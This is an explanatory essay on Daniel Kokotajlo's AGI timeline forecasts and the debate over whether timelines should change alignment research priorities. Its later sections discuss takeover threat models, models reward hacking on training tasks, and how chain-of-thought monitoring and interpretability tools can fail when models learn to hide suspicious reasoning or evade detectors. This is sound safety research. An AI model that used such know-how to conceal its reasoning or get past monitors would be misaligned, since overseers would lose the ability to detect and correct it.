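# Daniel Kokotajlo on how AGI timelines should change alignment priorities

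## What Kokotajlo forecasts and why he expects AGI soon

Daniel Kokotajlo is an AI forecaster who has argued since 2020 that the expected arrival date of very capable AI should affect how people try to reduce its risks. According to his forum profile, he left a philosophy PhD to work at AI Impacts, which studies the future course of AI. He then worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organization concerned with worst-case outcomes, and later on governance at OpenAI. He quit OpenAI because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. He now directs the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts and scenarios.

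Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people can do, though definitions vary. Kokotajlo's early posts use a different milestone, transformative AI, which is AI that brings a change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. In this literature, a "timeline" is a probability distribution over the date when AI reaches a given milestone, and a "short" timeline puts much of the probability on dates in the near future. Forecasters measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations the computer performs, counted in FLOP. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten, so twelve OOMs are a factor of a trillion.

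Throughout his work, Kokotajlo makes three claims that are easy to confuse: AGI is near, its date matters for decisions, and more forecasting work is worth the effort. Someone can accept any one of them without accepting the others. His argument that AGI is near began as an objection to someone else's model.

### A trillion times more compute

The model came from Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. In 2020 she estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI using only the methods available at the time. Nobody knew the amount, so she gave a probability distribution spanning many orders of magnitude. She based it on comparisons with the human brain and, at the high end, on the computation evolution performed in producing the brain (about 10^41 FLOP). She then projected how fast the price of computation would fall, how much more developers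 would spend, and how far improved algorithms would reduce the computation needed. Combining these gives the probability that developers can afford a sufficient training run by any given year. Her median was 2050, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

Kokotajlo tinkered with her spreadsheet and found that most of his disagreements hardly mattered. For instance, she assumed that computing would get cheaper more slowly than it had in the past, but restoring the old rate moved her median only to about 2045. The distribution over required computation did matter, and in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, Kokotajlo (2021) tried to isolate this disagreement with a thought experiment. He imagined that in 2016 every computer had magically become a trillion times faster, with memory and bandwidth to match, so that projects that in reality used 10^23 FLOP would have used 10^35.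 He then asked what people could have built by the end of 2020, and how likely it is that some of it would have been transformative.

Kokotajlo sketched five projects. Three were a game-playing system the size of a human brain, a rerun of evolution in a virtual world, and automated engineering by massive simulation. The other two deserve more detail because one resembles what companies later built and the other drew the sharpest criticism.

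"Amp(GPT-7)" starts with a language model of 10^17 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), nearly a million times as many as GPT-3 had, and trains it on the world's text, audio and video. Users then write a library of prompts that turn the model into small tools: one breaks a vague question into parts, another picks the most plausible option from a list, a third checks a claim against a web search. Next come programs that call these tools in sequence, and programs that call those programs, until the whole thing works as a kind of office bureaucracy that takes in news, makes plans and writes notes to its future self. Finally an evolutionary search runs 50,000 such bureaucracies for 100 million steps each, keeps the best, and repeats this for 50,000 generations. By Kokotajlo's count the search costs about 1.5 × 10^35 FLOP. (A commenter pointed out that he had overstated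 the cost per step threefold, and he agreed.)

"Neuromorph" begins with a brain scan. Scans in 2020 were too coarse to copy a person, so the project fills in the missing details at random, within the limits of biology, and simulates the result for a year to see whether it learns anything. At 1.2 million FLOP per neuron per second, a simulated year takes around 10^25 FLOP. The compute budget is enough for 100,000 generations of 100,000 brains, with the search adjusting the unknown details as it goes.

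Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that at least one such project would produce transformative AI within the five years. He wrote that he would have said 99% if he had not allowed for error and for other people's opinions. Cotra's distribution had its midpoint at about 10^35 FLOP, which corresponds to an answer of 50%.

For a reader who answers 80%, compared with Cotra's 50%, the median moves from about 2050 to about 2040. Kokotajlo moves 30 percentage points of probability from above the 10^35 mark to below it. He spreads them in proportion to the probability already there, so the curve below the mark gets taller but keeps its shape. Each cumulative probability up to the mark is therefore multiplied by 80/50, or 1.6. Cotra's 30% point, which fell a little after 2040, becomes the 48% point, close to the new median. Kokotajlo's own answer of 90% would put the median at Cotra's old 28% point, slightly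 earlier again. He thought the method conservative because it leaves a cliff at 10^35, where the probability suddenly drops by a factor of four, and smoothing the cliff would shift still more probability toward smaller amounts of compute.

### Objections and replies

The argument in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* may get its force simply from the size of a trillion. Critics complained that the five projects describe what goes into the computers and leave the reader to imagine impressive results. Kokotajlo replied that a trillion conveys nothing to him either, which is why he wrote out concrete projects. He said the real argument rested on measured trends. Language models had improved smoothly as they grew, and the larger ones had picked up abilities that nobody trained into them directly, such as learning a task from a few examples. If those trends are extended over several more orders of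 magnitude, the results look formidable. But he had not written that argument down. He conceded in the comments that he had "left it up to the reader to draw conclusions," partly for lack of space and partly because he did not want to publish a persuasive recipe for AGI. The 90% is therefore a judgment, and the post gives less support for it than the precision of the later arithmetic might suggest.

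Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, criticized Neuromorph in the same comments. He considered running the procedure on the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. Simulating 100 generations of 100 worms, each living one day, would take about 3 × 10^17 FLOP, or roughly three dollars' worth of computing, so he asked why nobody had produced a convincing worm. Kokotajlo answered that worms are harder per neuron than people, because a worm's genes can specify every cell individually, while a human brain has far too many cells for that and must rely on general rules. Shah replied that a worm a hundred times harder would still cost only $300. Kokotajlo had already rated Neuromorph the least likely of the five to work, though still above 50%, and its failure would do little to weaken the case for the other four. But the exchange shows that his confidence went well beyond the available evidence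 on a project that could be checked on a small scale.

A group of reviewers raised a different objection. They asked why a thought experiment set at 10^35 FLOP should shorten anyone's timeline when nobody would have that much compute any time soon. Kokotajlo said that he did not expect it soon either. The thought experiment sets a likely ceiling on how much compute AGI requires. If 10^35 FLOP is very probably enough, the probability previously assigned to larger requirements has to shift to smaller ones, including some that companies will be able to meet within a few years.

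The ten-year figure assumes that the freed probability spreads proportionally over the smaller amounts of compute, and a reader may reject that assumption. As one participant in the discussion correctly pointed out, evidence that 10^35 FLOP suffices might only raise the odds on amounts just short of it and leave the odds on 10^29 unchanged. A coin example shows how this can happen. Suppose you score 1 if a first coin lands heads, 2 if it lands tails and a second coin lands heads, and 3 if both land tails. The chances are 50%, 25% and 25%. If you then learn that the second coin landed heads, a score of 3 is impossible, but the chance of a 1 is still 50%, and all the freed probability goes to 2.

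Kokotajlo's better argument is that forecasters should spread their probability smoothly over how much extra compute transformative AI might need. Someone who puts 80% on twelve extra orders of magnitude being enough, but very little on six, must think eleven far more likely than thirteen, and nobody in 2021 knew enough about AI to distinguish them so finely. The most lopsided curve that he could draw for such a person still left 20% for six orders of magnitude or fewer, which implied roughly a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2030. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher and author of a long report on AI risk, gave him a test case with more cautious numbers, 65% by twelve and 25% by six. Kokotajlo entered a midpoint of ten into a newer model of AI progress and got a 50% chance of runaway progress by 2033.

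That result depends on how fast the world moves through the orders of magnitude, which Kokotajlo had also forecast. He wrote that transformative AI would come by 2030 if six extra orders of magnitude were enough with 2020's ideas, and probably also if eight were enough.

Training compute and algorithmic efficiency give a rough estimate of where things stand in 2026. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year took under 10^26 FLOP to train. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Over six years, that compounds to a factor of about 47,000, so 10^26 FLOP in 2026 is equivalent to roughly 10^31 FLOP with 2020 methods. That is nearly eight orders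 of magnitude above 10^23 and about four below 10^35.

None of this directly tests Kokotajlo's 90% claim, which was about 10^35 FLOP, a level nobody has reached even on this generous conversion. The conversion also treats better algorithms as equivalent to more computation, though some of what current methods achieve may have been beyond the methods of 2020 at any affordable scale. Errors in the assumed yearly gain also compound. Fourfold gains would give about 4 × 10^29 FLOP, while tenfold gains would give 10^32. The calculation does bear on his claim about pace, which looks too cautious, if anything.

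### Later forecasts, and what they were forecasts of

Kokotajlo's dates have moved several times since, in both directions, and so has the milestone, which makes the series easy to misread.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, took 2027 as the single most likely year for AGI. According to their own note, their medians were somewhat later. A distribution with a long tail of late dates peaks before its midpoint. People often confuse the two figures. The podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, for example, introduced an interview with Kokotajlo by giving 2027 as his original median, for superintelligence. By the time of that interview, his median was 2029, with a 10–20% chance that progress would hit a long plateau.

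In December 2025 the group's new model put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its old one had. The change came mostly from the group becoming less optimistic about how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding; new evidence contributed less. The model forecasts the arrival of the Automated Coder, an AI that a leading AI company would keep using for coding even if that meant losing all its human software engineers. The group extrapolated from measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's "time horizon" is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI can complete with a given reliability. The group guessed what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, then adjusted for limits on computing and for AI's own contribution to research.

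Kokotajlo's instincts suggested shorter timelines than the forecasting model did, though he mostly deferred to the model. He felt that five years had brought so much progress that full coding automation could hardly be more than five years away. He observed that people kept announcing limits to the current approach and developers kept overcoming them. Two limits still seemed plausible to him. Models do not keep learning from experience after training as people do, and they need far more data than people to learn the same thing.

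In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought his median for the Automated Coder forward again, from late 2029 to mid 2028. He now thought time horizons were doubling every 4 months rather than every 5.5. A new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had also impressed him enough that he cut the horizon he required from three years of human work to one.

In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added a method simple enough to check by hand. It defines uplift as the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers, and assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put present uplift at 2x, the doubling time at 5 months, and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20x. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. The inputs are uncertain. Anthropic's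 employees reported an uplift of 4x in a survey, while a METR study had measured between 1.04x and 1.2x, which METR itself thought too low. Weighing this method with two others, Kokotajlo gave a median of November 2027 and a range from January 2027 (10% likely by then) to April 2030 (90%). Using the same evidence, his co-authors chose January 2029 and January 2030.

His August forecast also gave even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029, meaning an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. This milestone is harder than the Automated Coder because it requires good judgment about which experiments to run as well as the skill to run them. Three months later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which Kokotajlo co-wrote, said the Superhuman AI Researcher will likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial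 deliberate slowdown.

### The estimate behind the November revision

The main cause was a single report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data on performance, computing and staffing, along with employee surveys, and interviewed about fifteen employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes METR's findings that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, that growth in training compute did not explain the change, and that, tentatively, AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

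Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI progress was therefore 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been (80% of a doubling, on a logarithmic scale, is 2^0.8, or about 1.74). Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why this is substantial. Better models come from more computing as well as better algorithms, so doubling the overall pace through algorithms alone requires them to improve two to three times as fast as before. Better algorithms, in turn, depend on both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If labor and experiments matter about equally, the speed-up in labor has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or between four and nine times. After allowing for easy discoveries running out faster, she estimates about ten times, with a good deal of uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally report twelve.

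Kokotajlo's settings for the group's model were the most aggressive of any author's, but even they had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7x or more in November 2026. The group then kept only the simulated futures that matched the new figure, and the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher in those futures was February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of just 1.2x in May pushed the date later, and simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid 2028.

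A surprise this large counts against the model, but it is also some reason to doubt the measurement. Lorica reports that the acceleration ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and is 1.4x when the comparison includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of what it redacted could plausibly be read in several ways. Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. If the old model deserves any trust, the best estimate of AI's contribution is probably somewhat under 1.7x, and the date correspondingly later. Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator who had long expected fast progress, reached a similar view in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He gave a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 slightly less than even odds, and said he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

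Other evidence of acceleration does not settle what is causing it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong signs of acceleration in three of four measures in April, but attributed it to reasoning models, a new kind of system that works through a problem at length before answering. One good idea can speed up progress for a while even if AI has not taken over any of the research. Google DeepMind saw no significant speed-up in its own progress, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's position has since become less clear. Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind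 chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026).

Broader panels of forecasters expect AGI much later. Kokotajlo's group gives surveys of experts little weight, arguing that the answers vary with the wording; a 2023 survey of AI academics produced a median of 2047 or 2116 depending on how the question defined AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) is harder to dismiss because it also polled superforecasters, people with unusually good prediction records. Its milestone was AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that this happens within the century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. Those dates are compatible with a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, which needs to excel at only one occupation, and the panel answered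 in April and May, months before METR's report. But the November update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. That milestone is much closer to the panel's, and on it the two groups disagree by about twenty years.

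## His argument that the date should change what researchers do

Kokotajlo thinks a gap of twenty years between forecasts matters in practice because people worried about AI should do different work depending on when they expect AGI. A plan achieves nothing if its results come after people have lost the power to reduce the risk. Someone choosing between plans should therefore weigh the chance that each one finishes in time, and shorter timelines reduce that chance most for slow plans. One reader who already expected AGI soon took this as a reason to avoid most graduate degrees.

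### The point of no return

In *The date of AI Takeover* (2020), Kokotajlo argued that the deadline for reducing AI risk is the point of no return, the day when people trying to reduce the risk lose the ability to reduce it much. This may come years before the more obvious deadline, the day an AI takes political control of the world.

In one, a company has built a superhuman AGI and still keeps it confined, but nobody knows how to align it (make it pursue the goals its developers intend). Other developers are close behind, and there is no time to convince them of the danger. They will release an unaligned AGI, and only another unaligned AGI could oppose it. The conquest may take years, but the outcome is already settled.

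In another example, which doesn't require superhuman AI, many limited systems spread through the economy and improve much faster than the methods for making them safe. They earn so much money that any attempt to slow them down or keep them out of positions of power meets overwhelming political opposition. People would have needed to do the safety research or build a political movement before the systems became so profitable.

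In the last example AI is still mediocre at everything except persuasion. Persuasion tools have made public debate so tribal that governments and AI companies listen only to the factions with the most money and data, and warnings about AI do not get through. Kokotajlo added that the tools might make the people working on AI risk fall out with one another or get worse at finding the truth.

These examples show that the deadline may not be the date AGI arrives, so a forecast of AGI is only evidence about the deadline. If persuasion tools are the danger, the deadline could fall long before AGI, and even someone with long timelines might have little time. If the first AGI turns out to be controllable, people may keep a good deal of influence after it arrives.

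At the end of the post, Kokotajlo conceded that influence might also be lost gradually over years, and that the loss might have begun years earlier. He asked readers to keep these possibilities in mind but did not rework the argument around them. A critic later complained that he had treated the normal case as an afterthought. On this view, a point of no return exists only relative to some means of intervening, just as the moment when it is too late to catch a falling ball depends on the net, because a stronger net can stop a faster ball. The critic also thought that a pessimist should place most of the loss in the past, some of it at the founding of OpenAI and some as early as 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not drop everything to work on alignment.

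Kokotajlo replied that he had always meant the point to be relative to a particular group and its current influence. Earlier losses do not count, and the point comes when the group has lost most of its remaining influence. This definition is reasonable, but it no longer identifies the sharp date that the post's title implies.

### Two projects

The argument works without a precise date, as this example shows (the numbers are invented, not Kokotajlo's). Project A takes one year and is worth 1, while Project B takes six years and is worth 3. Each is worthless if it finishes after the window for reducing the risk has closed, so its expected value is its worth multiplied by the chance that it finishes in time.

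| | Chance window is open at year one | Chance window is open at year six | Expected value of A | Expected value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer timeline | 95% | 80% | 0.95 | 2.4 |
| Shorter timeline | 80% | 20% | 0.8 | 0.6 |

B is much better on the longer timeline, but A is better on the shorter one. Because B is worth three times as much, the two tie when a window still open after one year has a one-in-three chance of staying open for the next five. That chance, which is the year-six chance divided by the year-one chance, is 0.84 on the longer timeline and 0.25 on the shorter.

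If the chance of the window closing is the same every year, A and B are equally good when that chance is about 20%, which puts the median closing date roughly three years away. Someone whose median moves from thirty years away to ten should therefore stay with B, while someone whose median moves from ten years to two should switch to A.

The same arithmetic works if influence declines gradually. The share of today's influence that remains replaces the chance that the window is open, assuming that a project's worth shrinks in proportion. If a fifth of that influence remains at year six, B is again worth 0.6.

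Real choices are less simple than this example, which ignores the five years that whoever finishes A has left for something else. A six-year project also usually produces something useful before the end, and different people can make different choices. The AI Futures Project's *What you can do about AI 2027* (2025) warned that humanity's fate might be decided within two years, but it also reminded people who could not contribute yet that the dates were uncertain. Even on the shorter timeline, B keeps a fifth of its value, so it is still the best choice for someone with no equivalent of A available.

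### Whether people have more influence if AGI comes soon

The example also assumes that a finished project does the same amount of good whether AGI comes soon or late, which may not hold. Writers on the subject use "leverage" to mean the good that a given effort does if AGI arrives at a given time. Suppose AGI has a 30% chance of coming soon and a 70% chance of coming late, but planning for the early case would do three times as much good if AGI comes soon as planning for the late case would if it comes late. Then planning for the early case has an expected value of 0.9 and planning for the late case 0.7, even though the late case is more than twice as likely.

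In November 2020, Kokotajlo put the question to other forum users in *What considerations influence whether I have more influence* (kokotajlod, 2020). He wrote that he and many colleagues were rethinking their priorities as their timelines shortened, but were "very unsure" which considerations mattered most and how they balanced.

He then offered several answers himself, most of which favored planning for an early AGI. Few people would have had time to start working on safety, so each one would matter more. He thought the field might also be neglected if AGI came very late, after a slump in AI had discredited the people who warned about it. The longer AGI took, the greater the chance that a world war or a collapse of public reasoning could take away everyone's influence first. He also thought he knew roughly who would build an early AGI. If it came within seven years, he gave OpenAI a 40%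 chance of building it, DeepMind 20% and everyone else 40%. People who cared about safety already worked at the leading companies. A later AGI might come from a government or a less sympathetic company, perhaps in Asia, where he had far fewer contacts.

He put money and knowledge on the other side, because both accumulate with time. He gave money little weight because he did not think a lack of it was holding the field back. Knowledge was harder to judge. People learn more the longer they wait, but if AGI is close, they already know more about what it will look like. He guessed that these effects roughly cancelled out.

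Other participants were less inclined to focus on early AGI. One doubted that anyone in the community could do much about it, because there was a commercial incentive to build it and much of the technique was already public. This respondent expected to have the most influence if AGI required a new insight, and thought the best strategy over long periods was to build up general resources, above all knowledge. Another expected to have little influence over an AGI that came within four years, and so planned for one arriving in four to twenty-five years. These differences partly reflect disagreements about AI, but they also reflect what each person was good at. A researcher with friends at OpenAI and a theorist hoping for a new paradigm could reasonably plan for different dates even if they agreed on when AGI was likely to arrive.

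A participant raised a more specific challenge to Kokotajlo's claim to know who would build an early AGI, asking why it should not come from a well-funded team at Facebook or a trading firm. Kokotajlo admitted that he was mostly repeating what he had heard. Events over the next six years partly supported his claim. Anthropic, whose internal data underlie his latest forecast, did not exist when he wrote, but its founders came from OpenAI, which he had ranked first.

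In the discussion, he leaned toward giving early AGI a little more weight than its probability alone would justify, and he invited people to argue against this. The question has not been clearly settled since. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, again cites neglect and predictability as reasons to act on shorter timelines, while Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) weighs those reasons against the extra resources and understanding a longer wait would bring.

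### Which research suits an early AGI

Predictability matters most for the choice of research topic. An AGI built in the next few years will probably resemble today's language models, because there is little time to replace them. In that case, researchers can experiment on systems similar to the one they are worried about. If AGI is decades away, it may work quite differently, and findings about current models may not carry over.

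Kokotajlo connected dates to methods in 2020, but he drew a gloomier conclusion. He thought an early AGI was more likely to come from ordinary deep learning, which he considered harder to make safe than a more transparent design. He counted this as a weak reason to think people could do more about a late AGI. In his 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, he put a 30–40% chance on the current approach petering out within a few years. AGI would then have to wait for a breakthrough, perhaps until 2030 or 2035.

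Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI systems, went further and based a research agenda on a date. In *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025), he asked what to do if AI could replace a top researcher by 2027. He assumed that such an AI would use the same basic design as current models, with more training by trial and error. He put keeping the models' written reasoning readable and honest near the top of his list. He would accept double the running cost for this in ordinary uses, and up to five times where the stakes are high.

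Current models work through hard problems by writing out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), which lists Kokotajlo among some forty co-authors, including researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, explains why this text is useful, though it does not argue from AGI dates. A transformer, the design behind almost all leading models, can do only a limited number of steps in sequence before it produces its next word. A longer chain of reasoning has to pass through the written text, where a person or another AI can read it. Developers also commonly reward only the final answer, which puts less pressure on the model to make its reasoning look innocent. Models caught cheating on tasks have written things like "Let's hack" in their reasoning.

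Reading a model's reasoning is far from a guarantee of catching harmful behavior, because some harmful acts may need little reasoning and a model may do part of its thinking without writing it down. Developers can also accidentally make the written reasoning less informative. If they penalize suspicious reasoning, the model may learn to leave the suspicious part out. Even rewarding pleasant answers can affect the reasoning, because the same network produces both. Korbak and colleagues want developers to measure how readable each model's reasoning is, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model.

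Kokotajlo's 2024 proposal, "Shoggoth+Face+Paraphraser," addresses some of these problems by dividing the work. One model, the Shoggoth (named after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction), does the reasoning. A separate model, the Face, writes the answer that users see, so the pressure to please falls on the Face. The Paraphraser rewords the reasoning before it reaches the Face, to scramble any code hidden in the wording. Hobbhahn cites the proposal as a concrete step toward the readable reasoning his plan depends on.

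In the interview, Kokotajlo called readable reasoning "a gift for science" because it lets researchers compare how a model thinks with how its developers meant it to think. But people in the industry had told him that it would probably last only a few more years. Having a huge model express its thoughts one English word at a time seems wasteful, and a model that passed long lists of numbers to itself could probably think better, though its reasoning would be much harder to read. He regarded every year without that change as good news. He also saw some good news in models already cheating openly on their training tasks. *AI 2027* had forecast this for 2026 or 2027, so its early appearance gave researchers more time to study the problem.

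He was moderately hopeful about interpretability, the attempt to read a model's thoughts from its internal activity. He thought that by the time AI progress takes off, researchers might have tools that show what a model is thinking about, most of the time and for most topics. Tools that still work after developers train against them would be harder to build. If a developer punishes a model whenever the tool detects thoughts of deception, the model may stop thinking about deception, or it may learn to think about it in ways the tool misses.

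Studying today's models is less likely to help with the AIs that come after the first AGI. Kokotajlo expects companies to automate AI research first, and the automated researchers to find the new paradigms that people now consider far off. So even if AGI comes soon, superintelligence may not reason in English or share much of the design of today's models. Work on current models would help mainly with the automated researchers. It would help with their successors only if people could trust the automated researchers to carry on the safety research.

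## The argument that the date rarely changes the right decision

Someone can accept that AGI may be near and still think that its date has little bearing on what anyone should do. The alignment researcher John Wentworth made this case in *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment* (johnswentworth, August 2022). He argued that, at any given time, a competent team would need at most about 18 months to build the best alignment idea available, run some basic tests and deploy it. (He guessed under six months, but allowed for planners' usual optimism.) If AGI is further off than that, researchers should be looking for better ideas, whether it is 10 years away or 100.

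Decisions about people require planning further ahead. A brilliant student may need three to five years of study before contributing anything important, while an experienced researcher can contribute now but may already be near the limit of their ability. An organization should therefore favor the experienced researcher if it expects AGI within about five years, and invest heavily in students if it expects AGI any later.

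### Whether good research pays off along the way

A commenter called sudo objected that some research is useful only after years of work. Defining precisely what an agent is might be an example. Other work, such as better ways of confining an AI, could help soon but might gain only a few weeks. Researchers would then have to choose between a slow, valuable project and a quick, modest one, and the right choice would depend partly on when AGI arrives.

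Wentworth agreed that this was where they differed. He expects important basic research to come from problems that block many approaches at once, so solving one helps with something right away. His work on abstraction grew out of the theory of agents, but he thought it might also be useful for interpretability. If all good research were like this, the date would matter less. But research that helps early may still produce most of its value late, in which case a deadline counts against it.

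Jacob Cannell, another commenter, thought the time for useful theory work ends much earlier than 18 months before AGI. Other people had worked out the basic aerodynamics decades before the Wright brothers tested their flyers. If AGI is less than ten years off, Cannell argued, most of the theory behind it already exists, and a new research career that produces nothing for five years will probably come too late to influence AGI. If it is less than five years off, he suggested becoming a research engineer or getting to know the people who will build it.

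The most popular objection in the discussion came from Daniel Paleka, who said that the date predicts whether the first dangerous systems will resemble today's. Findings about the inner workings of transformers might not carry over to another design. Wentworth agreed that the design was highly relevant, but said that people who forecast dates would do more useful work by forecasting the design directly. He argued that, if anything, the design that succeeds first determines the date, rather than the reverse.

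Adam Jermyn replied that if humanity lost the ability to make computer chips tomorrow, AGI would come later, and the delay would give researchers time to invent designs that nobody has yet thought of. So news unrelated to AI design can change which design one should expect. Jermyn has the stronger argument. Predicting which design will reach AGI first requires estimating how long each will take, so answering Wentworth's preferred question requires forecasting dates.

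Kokotajlo did not take part in the discussion. His forecasts have since made the 18-month limit much less of an obstacle to his argument, because a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 would fall inside it. The limit doesn't require confidence in such a date, since Wentworth told a commenter that timelines matter when there is a "nontrivial probability of takeoff" on the order of 18 months. By Wentworth's reasoning, someone who accepts Kokotajlo's latest forecast should put the best available alignment idea into practice now.

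### What people would do anyway

Miles Brundage, who then worked on policy at OpenAI, had raised a broader doubt a month before Wentworth. In *Why AGI timeline research/discourse might be overrated*, Brundage (2022) argued that timelines of one year and a hundred years call for different actions, but that most of the useful work is the same over a more reasonable range. He argued that companies need better ways to assess risk and coordinate with one another, and that governments need capable staff and should start on serious regulation. All of this, in his view, is worth doing as quickly as possible whenever AGI arrives.

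He also thought that making correct forecasts had not helped him and his colleagues prepare very much. Between 2020 and 2022, they were confident that AI would get much better at producing language and images, and they were right. But they still had to study each system's risks when it arrived, and to persuade people who had ignored the earlier predictions.

Brundage separately argued that more forecasting would have little value, because surveys and reports had already shown that AGI this century was plausible, and slightly better ones were unlikely to persuade people who remained unconvinced. This could be true even if the date matters a great deal.

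Carl Shulman, a researcher who commented on the post, replied that the date can change how much money is worth spending. Suppose, for illustration, that a measure would be worth $10 billion if AGI arrives within ten years and nothing otherwise. At a 10% chance of that, it is worth spending up to $1 billion on the measure, and at a 20% chance up to $2 billion, so a measure that costs $1.5 billion is worth funding only at the higher probability. Shulman thought that funding a favored AI company, chip production or American political campaigns could absorb billions a year. Brundage doubted that these options were as sensitive to the date as they looked, because funding a company might also help to shape norms and public attitudes over a longer period. But he said that if he rewrote the post, he would probably include them as a prominent counterexample.

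The date can also matter over decades, which is harder to reconcile with Wentworth's limits. Some funders have turned down reprogenetics, here meaning the use of reproductive technology to raise human intelligence, because they think AGI will come too soon for it to help. Suppose the work needs 20 years. If the chance of AGI within that time is 40% rather than 90%, the chance that the work matures first is 60% rather than 10%, and the work is worth six times as much.

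Brundage said he would change his mind if he saw several past cases in which timeline research had led people to revise their plans sensibly, in ways the evidence already available could not have justified. He would also have been moved by realistic examples of policies that differ substantially with the date, or by signs that timeline research was a good stepping stone to the other work he valued.

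Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, offers some policy examples in *What if the timelines are correct?* (2025), an issue of his newsletter Import AI. One is to require companies to submit their models to outside testers before release, which was voluntary at the time. Someone who expects serious danger soon might want this, but it slows development and can provoke a backlash, as the California bill SB 1047 did in 2024. The example only partly meets Brundage's request, because he had asked about dates within a range that probably excluded the next few years, and mandatory testing is an example of what to do if AGI is closer than that.

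In 2025 the leader of PauseAI US, which campaigns for an indefinite halt to frontier AI development, took the argument further, saying that a plan is probably too fragile if every new forecast changes it. People had abandoned projects that might do the most good in 2029 and spent months searching for faster ones, which tended to be worse. They treated the median date as a cutoff and forgot that a project can do good before it is finished, and that AGI may well arrive after the median.

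This is good advice, but it still requires a forecast. To add up the good a project would do before AGI across all possible arrival dates, a planner needs to know roughly how likely those dates are. The advice does rule out overreacting to changes in the median. One alignment researcher, asked how he would respond if his whole distribution moved closer by half, said probably not much would change. He would care more about having influence with the people building AGI, but he was already well placed for that. If the distribution stretched to twice its length, he thought he might move to more unusual theoretical work.

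### Weighing probability by leverage

In a note, Forethought calculates the value of particular kinds of work rather than asking in general whether the date matters. It considers three dates for the full automation of AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. For each date, the value of work against AI takeover is the probability of that date, multiplied by how much the work would reduce the risk if that date is right and by how good the future would be without a takeover. People who discuss leverage often leave out the last factor. The note's two contributors estimated it separately, on a scale where 1 is a near-certain chance of an almost ideal future.

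| AI research fully automated by the end of | First estimate | Second estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

Both put the middle date highest. An early AGI carries more risk that a handful of people will seize power, while a late one is more likely to come under the influence of authoritarian governments, especially China's.

A researcher might be able to cut the risk of takeover by 1.5 percentage points if the date is 2027, but by only 1 point if it is 2035. On the first set of estimates, the early date gives 1.5 × 0.21, or 0.315, against 0.27 for the later one. On the second set, the results are nearly equal, at 0.066 and 0.068. Which date deserves more attention then depends on how likely each one is. If 2027 is half as likely as 2035, the later date does on both sets of estimates; if it is twice as likely, the earlier date does.

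Forethought concludes that work against takeover probably has the most leverage if AGI is two to ten years away. Within that range, shorter timelines favor direct work by experienced people, who can start immediately. Longer timelines favor money, since it would be hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in two years, and a slower approach to superintelligence might let funders hire large numbers of roughly human-level AI researchers that are still under control. Work to improve the future assuming no takeover, such as preventing coups, has the most leverage if AGI is more than ten years away.

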